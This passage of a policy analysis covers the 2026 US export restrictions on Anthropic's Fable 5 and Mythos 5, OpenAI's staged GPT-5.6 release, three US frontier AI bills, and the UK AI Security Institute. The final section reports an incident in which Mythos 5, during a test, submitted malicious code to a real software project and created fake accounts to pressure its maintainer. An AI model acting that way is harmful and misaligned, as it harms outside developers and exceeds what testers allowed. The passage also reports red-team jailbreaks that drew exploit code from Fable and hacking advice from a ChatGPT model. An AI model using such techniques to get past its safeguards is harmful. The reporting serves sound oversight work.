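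Section 3 of the order covers frontier models. It put the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security in charge of the work, the last two acting through the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gave them 60 days and required them to consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention the testing centre, so the centre could contribute only through a superior, whom the lead officials had to consult but could overrule. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that some officials had pushed for the traditional security agencies to take charge of AI security.

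The lead officials also had to decide how capable a model must be in their classified cyber tests to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. Neither Commerce nor NIST is among those consulted. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not count unless it also crossed the cyber threshold.

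The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Because the 30 days end when the first partners get access, the general public could wait much longer.

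Section 3 ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give to a department. Section 5 also denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Secretary could therefore still use his export powers against a model, and the company could not sue him to enforce section 3. The law and policy site Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme this way in any case, because the order invokes no statute and courts would immediately block a permit system without one.

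### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. In the weeks before the launch, the American government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

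Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

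The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, in which a tester had found a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find. In its statement on the day, Anthropic did not mention a request to pull the model. It described only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and called the affair a misunderstanding.

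Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

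Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. One official's remarks to Axios, which Transformer quotes, support that reading. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason is separate from the jailbreak, since repairing Fable would not have hardened the government's networks. The timing also fits, as Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and the 30-day deadlines in section 2 of the June order ran out on 2 July. That may be a coincidence, because Anthropic had a repair ready by then.

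The government allowed the more dangerous model, Mythos 5, to return first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. The permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the models, because it could vet a short list of Mythos users but not the general public.

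Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. According to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW summarised, the company also agreed to look for and deal with security problems on its own initiative.

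### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner adds that OpenAI had certainly noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

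Nobody has published a letter ordering OpenAI to do anything. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate with safety institutes because refusing might bring stricter rules later. This reason applies more strongly here, because OpenAI had just seen the government act against a company that refused.

### Export rules applied to an online service

American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations on goods, software and technical information. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States and the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

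BIS usually makes rules in public, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it needs a licence for certain transactions from now on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This time the breadth was unprecedented, because the restriction covered every foreign national in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

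Lawyers doubt that the legal powers Lutnick cited fit the restrictions he imposed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out these doubts in most detail. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet he restricted citizens of every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models enabled. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Six days after Lutnick's letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter asking the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice steps that go with that power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

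The hardest legal question is whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable receives answers but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Its deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein points out that the bill would hardly have been needed if the law already covered such access.

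Commerce does have some arguments on its side. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese companies doing this. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools, though Lutnick's letter was about the models, not particular answers. Export law fits the weights best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein finds the authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay finds it novel and uncertain.

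A company in Anthropic's position has few ways to get such an order reviewed. It can apply for a licence from the department that imposed the control. Under the export regulations, it can also appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, but in this case his superior had signed the letter. Challenging the order in court is harder than challenging most federal decisions, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington applied that exemption against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a Commerce blacklist. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department clearly exceeded its powers, though the latter claim is very hard to win.

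Legion Legaltech, a third party, sued over the Fable controls in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model's output is protected informational material. The department withdrew the controls a week later. A control like this costs a company revenue every day, and negotiating will nearly always end it sooner than litigating, even for a company with a good case.

### Whose influence it was

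On the scale of recorded influence, the June decisions earn the highest grades in this reference so far:

| Model | Effect on the release | Dates in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic withdrew it from all users | 12 June to 1 July | 3 |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew it, then restored it for approved American organisations | 12 June to 26 June | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited it to trusted partners | 26 June to about 8 July | 2 |

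The evidence for these grades is unusually good. Bloomberg published the 12 June letter, Lutnick and Anthropic both confirmed that the controls had ended, and OpenAI said publicly that it was acting on a government request.

The testing centre had none of this influence. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch. The order to withdraw it followed a report from a private company, whose chief executive took it directly to officials. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, complained that the government had disabled a model it had itself reviewed, within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had justified the withdrawal.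 But this is only Anthropic's account, and the company had good reason to report it favourably. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he credited an evaluation by BIS, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

BIS controls exports and has no mandate for AI safety. Lutnick used it because its law allowed him to act immediately and in private. The agencies that the June order had put in charge were still building their process, and Kessler's testimony means they had no formal say in the letter. Only three people's roles are on record. Lutnick signed the letters, Jassy raised the alarm, and Sacks defended the decision in public. Anthropic also lists the offices it dealt with in the ten weeks to the end of June, including those of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, the Treasury, and the security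 agencies. There is no record of how far any of them pressed for the withdrawal.

### Concern about cyberattacks, or a quarrel with Anthropic

Officials had reasons to worry about the model regardless of who had made it. Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do had already prompted the June order, and the warning about Fable came from one of Anthropic's own investors. Two weeks later the government also held back a model from OpenAI, a company with which it had no comparable dispute. It let Fable return once Anthropic had repaired the weakness, which would be surprising if its only aim was to damage the company.

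However, the government was already in open conflict with Anthropic before the export order. After the company resisted letting the military use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The digital rights group EFF sees the order as part of a pattern of singling out Anthropic. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, said the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

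Anthropic's tests also make the stated danger look small. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sacks, however, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's results show that this demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but not what a more determined user could have got out of Fable with the same technique. Lutnick's letter contained no analysis to compare with these results.

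Anthropic has since proposed a way to settle such arguments, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. No such standard existed in June, so Lutnick did not have to show that the danger met a set threshold.

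If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a direct request before the letter, the government treated the two companies consistently, because it asked both to hold back and compelled only the one that refused. If officials gave Anthropic no real chance to respond, the government's different treatment of OpenAI is much harder to defend. The statement to Axios that officials had first tried to get Anthropic to pause supports Sacks, but it came from the same administration.

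Both motives probably played a part. The concern about cyberattacks seems real, and the quarrel may explain why officials moved so fast and did not give their reasons. Under the theory of costly signals, the milder action against OpenAI is better evidence of commitment, because a government that holds back a leading American model normally loses industry goodwill and investor confidence. It may lose nothing by punishing a company it dislikes, and may even please its supporters. Neither action bound the government, since Lutnick imposed and removed the controls by letter. The concern was about hacking, and nothing in the public record of June suggests that officials acted out of fear that a model might escape human control.

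### A framework the public cannot read

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by early August. On 4 August, officials previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House does not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Semafor reported that companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

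One known limit of the framework is that it explicitly places no restriction on open models once a developer has released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell reported at the time that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

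Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. His earlier piece for the Center for American Progress argues more fully that the government now runs a "de facto" licensing system, in which it sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model. The system is voluntary in name, but the treatment of Anthropic is a warning to any company that considers refusing. He also worries about favouritism, and gives the hypothetical example of the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not.

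Calling this licensing is largely fair, since Anthropic needed an actual licence and OpenAI waited for permission. But licensing systems usually publish the criteria a product must meet, and neither company had any to work from. Just Security's point that courts would strike down a mandatory scheme is only partly reassuring, because courts have no scheme to review when a company gives in to an informal request.

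Many of the system's critics do not object to the power itself. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic said on the day of the order that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Thierer, however, opposes licensing as such and expects the secret version to be more burdensome than anything the Biden administration attempted.

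The White House's SI Force, which coordinates AI policy, has since asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by a deadline of 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, Transformer). The draft Great American AI Act contains a similar requirement, but Congress has not enacted the Act.

### Three bills for a regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and what a developer must do before release:

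| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
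| Status | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Trahan as a cosponsor. That version required model cards, risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and placed more duties on larger developers. It also set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. In Hashim's view, the MONITOR Act would put the administration's current practice into law by requiring approval before each release of an advanced model.

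The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and published a draft soon afterwards. Government staff would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company that built it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. The testing centre could also make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight of their work. Hashim reads this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

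It would also need the most staff, because its regulator could not leave the tests to outside organisations. Placing five evaluators in each of six companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would cost $10.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical employee. That is slightly more than the testing centre's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026. A regulator under the MONITOR or FRONTIER Act could be smaller, but it would still need enough experts to judge the quality of verification reports.

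The choice of the Commerce Department is open to question, since some lawmakers have discussed moving the testing centre out of it. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block a release to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, who also sent the letter to Anthropic. A writer in War on the Rocks, a site on defence policy, proposed a separate statutory agency to review the security of AI models, partly to keep politics and personality out of the process. The bills would still improve on the situation in June 2026 by giving the Secretary's power a basis in AI law, but that alone would not prevent its selective use. Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, while most other measures, including regular testing, would take 18 months to start.

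## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as the American testing centre, with several times the money and staff and far better access to the head of government. But no developer has to show it a model or act on its findings. Its record therefore indicates how far money, talent and that access can affect model releases without legal power.

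### From taskforce to security institute

The companies that the institute examines helped prompt its creation. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. They told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, he recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government set up a taskforce on frontier AI that year and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November, when the government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led the taskforce, still chaired the institute in mid-2026. He had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion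 by May 2026.

The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, included both safety and security in the institute's scope, along with the study of both openly available and restricted models. The institute's research would give ministers and regulators evidence and technical tools, but any regulating would be left to other bodies.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched its focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement, which the defence industry body ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, promised closer work with the national security community.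 The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it saw as part of a government turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security.

The name change seems to have altered the institute's emphasis more than the range of its research. In June 2026 the institute still listed research on whether models behave as intended, how to control a model that does not, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. The American centre's task list includes no examples of this kind.

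### Money and staff

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had more than £15 million to give to outside researchers and priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Its total staff is probably larger than the roughly 100 employees The New York Times counted, because the institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its technical staff.

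Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22 per cent of the annual budget. The other 78 per cent would be left for computing, contractors and other staff, for which the American centre has little money.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for the institute without specifying the period it would cover. Spending it all in one year would nearly triple the institute's budget. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the budget to £106 million a year, and over five years to £90 million. Larger reported totals cover much more than the institute. For example, the £500 million that Downing Street later credited to the Budget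 also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The annual funding is stronger evidence of commitment than the new promise. A Conservative government founded the institute, and Labour has funded it under two prime ministers since 2024. These are instalment costs in Quek's sense, because each government had to decide again to pay them.

### Six, nine or nearly fifty times the American budget

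Press accounts give very different ratios between the British and American budgets because they compare different sums. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million.

| British money | American money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million for one year ($89 million) | $15 million: one year's appropriation and half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
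| £66 million for one year ($89 million) | $10 million: one year's appropriation | 8.9 |
| £360 million, period not stated ($480 million) | $10 million: one year's appropriation | 48 |

The smallest ratio matches the "almost six times" that Transformer reported in July 2026, which was correct for that American fiscal year. The loan ended with that year, so the ratio has probably been about nine since October. An estimate of eight uses the same amounts but a weaker pound, converting £66 million to $82.5 million at $1.25, roughly the rate in early 2025.

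The largest ratio of British to American funding comes from The New York Times, which reported that £360 million of government money backed the institute and that the American centre would receive about $10 million "this year". Comparing the two figures exaggerates the annual gap about fivefold, because £360 million would last the institute almost five and a half years at £66 million a year.

Nine to one is the fairest ratio for comparing the two bodies' funding, but not the two governments' funding. It leaves out the British institute's computing access and the classified work on AI at America's National Security Agency, which has no published budget. If Congress granted the $27 million that the president requested for fiscal 2027, the ratio would drop to about 3.3, not counting any of the new British money.

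### From a science ministry to the Cabinet Office

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the department in his first week as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, along with AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office and houses a new AI Taskforce.

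Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cited a summary saying that the changes put the institute under this new unit at the centre of government. He found it unclear how much of the work the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. At the end of November, the institute's own website still placed it under the abolished department.

| | June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
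|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office |
| Directors | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser | Vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce |
| Kanishka Narayan | Junior minister for AI | Minister for AI, attending Cabinet without full Cabinet rank |

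Leung is the clearest example of the institute's access to Downing Street. She previously led OpenAI's governance team, and while she was the institute's technology chief she also advised Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new posts in September. Her new title attaches her to the taskforce instead of to the Prime Minister personally, but the taskforce is part of his office. De Zoete also knew Downing Street well, having advised Sunak on AI in 2023.

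The institute also has close links with the intelligence services. Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, which works with the institute on cyber risks, is part of GCHQ. Such partners can tell the testers how real attackers work, and can act on findings that would be dangerous to publish. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times, so outsiders cannot fully judge its work.

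The move to the Cabinet Office took the institute out of a department that also promoted the technology industry, but did not remove the conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office must now also spread AI through the civil service, and the taskforce's brief includes using AI for growth. No statute fixes the institute's place in government. Burnham was able to move it within days of taking office, and a successor less interested in AI could move it somewhere obscure just as quickly.

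### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best evidence of the institute's access to the Prime Minister is a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They concluded, again stressing their uncertainty, that AI progress could outpace people's ability "to oversee and control" the systems, and that serious harm could follow.

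The next day, Burnham read these passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Downing Street put the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter online that afternoon.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published the same day. He also proposed four principles for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies: humans should be able to control AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and companies should keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. The institute is to publish proposals for international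 standards before the next G20 meeting.

The letter arrived on a Sunday and all of this followed on Monday, so officials had probably prepared the letter and the announcement together. Burnham also credited conversations with other leaders and with the AI companies, and he had spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute therefore did not change the Prime Minister's mind overnight, but its directors could put an alarming judgement about the whole industry in writing, and he chose to publish it. Five months earlier, American officials had told their testing centre to stop publishing reports on model reviews.

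None of this was binding on developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in independently evaluating their models.

### What voluntary access gives and withholds

Ministers have repeatedly declined to give the institute legal powers. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". In October, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer to a question about binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a collection of parliamentary answers, records both replies.

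Under this approach, a financial regulator would deal with a bank's AI system and a medical regulator with a hospital's. This is sensible for harms that arise in a particular industry, but much less useful for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a hospital, because the hospital's regulator has no say over the company that released the model. No British body is responsible for deciding whether such a model is safe enough to launch.

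The institute depends instead on what companies offer, which can work quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

Accounts differ on how much the companies reveal beyond the models themselves. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their safety methods but not their data or training techniques. Without details of training, testers can measure what a model does but are less likely to find out why or to predict what its successor will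 do.

Voluntary access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the company or the institute. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. By 12 October the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after what the British government described as work with developers and the American government. The institute apparently needed the American government's consent to test Google's model, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

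### The measures of 12 October 2026

By autumn 2026 ministers sounded more willing to legislate. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and science committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

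The legal changes under consideration that day were modest. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) committed the government to exploring stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. These might include ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and protection for essential services against autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Other measures needed no new law, such as using frontier models to find flaws in government systems and planning how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. Muncaster's report described the changes to the bill as definite amendments, but the government had committed only to considering them.

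The bill sets cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It requires these bodies to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises the fines for failing to comply. A duty to report AI incidents added to this bill would most naturally fall on a hospital or a data centre. A developer whose model misbehaved in its own laboratory might not have to report it.

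Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that success would depend on which organisations the regime covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incidents". She added that companies often discover agent incidents months late, so a duty to report would achieve little unless they also monitored their agents.

On 30 November Downing Street mentioned only one forthcoming amendment to the bill, a review of whether its new rules should cover government services. Even if Parliament adopted every change suggested in October, the institute would have no right to see a model before release, and no minister would gain the power to block its release. Narayan told companies that could not control a model's risks "do not release the system", but he had no power to compel them.

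### What the institute's tests have changed

The institute influences AI companies mainly through red-teaming, which means trying to defeat a model's safeguards. Its testers pose as malicious users, tell the company what got past the safeguards, and wait for a response. In spring 2026, they took about six hours to get past the safeguards against hacking advice on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. Xander Davies, who leads this work, said companies try to fix the problems and report back.

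OpenAI gave a more specific account in September 2025, writing that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The later company documents that Transformer compared also credit the institute with finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

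This rates a 1 on the scale of recorded influence, with better evidence than most claims at that grade. OpenAI and the testers describe the same process, and OpenAI named the products and the kinds of repair. A list of vulnerabilities in a system card is weaker evidence because it shows that the testers found something, but not always that the company fully repaired it.

The testers also missed the weakness in Fable's safeguards that led to the American order against the model, although they had worked on those safeguards before its June launch. They were looking for a broader kind of failure, so this does not prove that the British tests were poor. But a good result from the institute could not have protected Anthropic from that order.

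There is no public record of a company delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release on the institute's advice. Anthropic, rather than the institute, gets the credit for withholding Mythos from the public, because it had already announced that decision when the institute published its findings from testing the model. The institute may have privately persuaded a company to postpone a release, but neither side has said so. Both would benefit from showing that voluntary testing had stopped a dangerous launch.

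### Whether the institute needs legal powers

By October 2026, people in Westminster were openly asking whether this arrangement was enough. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and said it was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

The argument against giving the institute powers is that companies would stop cooperating. They hand over unreleased models and talk frankly about their weaknesses because the institute cannot use what it learns to punish them. If a finding could lead to a fine or a ban, company lawyers would probably restrict testers to whatever the law required. The largest developers are American, and Britain has little control over a model kept in California. A developer that disliked a British licensing rule could launch later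 in Britain, or not at all, and the institute would lose the early access that makes it useful. Recruitment might also suffer, since researchers who take a pay cut to study frontier models may be less willing to work as inspectors.

Supporters of a regulator reply that cooperation lasts only until a company refuses. The campaign group ControlAI argued in 2025 that company commitments remained voluntary even though Kyle had said Labour would make them mandatory, and it proposed an independent AI regulator. Sunak, who created the institute without powers, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Apparently, no company has yet gone ahead with a launch against the institute's advice. If one did, the institute could warn ministers or the public, but ministers have no specific power to stop the launch either. Araujo and colleagues thought companies cooperate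 partly because they fear stricter regulation, and ministers weakened that fear each time they ruled it out.

Events in 2026 favour the second argument, though not decisively. After the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, the company offered officials more early access, so coercion did not end cooperation. Burnham also told the Liaison Committee that some people in the AI companies had themselves said intervention was needed. But the American government has power over American companies that the British government lacks, and Anthropic could hardly have left the country. A company can also support scrutiny in general and still resist it in a particular case. Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would really accept his principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of an outside evaluator's published evidence.

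In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left the model connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards off. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and published an investigation in October. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about this incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. The incident seems to have done little damage to the institute's standing within government, since the Treasury announced the extra £120 million less than seven weeks later and Burnham called the institute "a global asset". The institute is now helping to plan the official response to incidents involving AI agents, but because it caused one itself, there is reason to give any duty to investigate them to another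 body.

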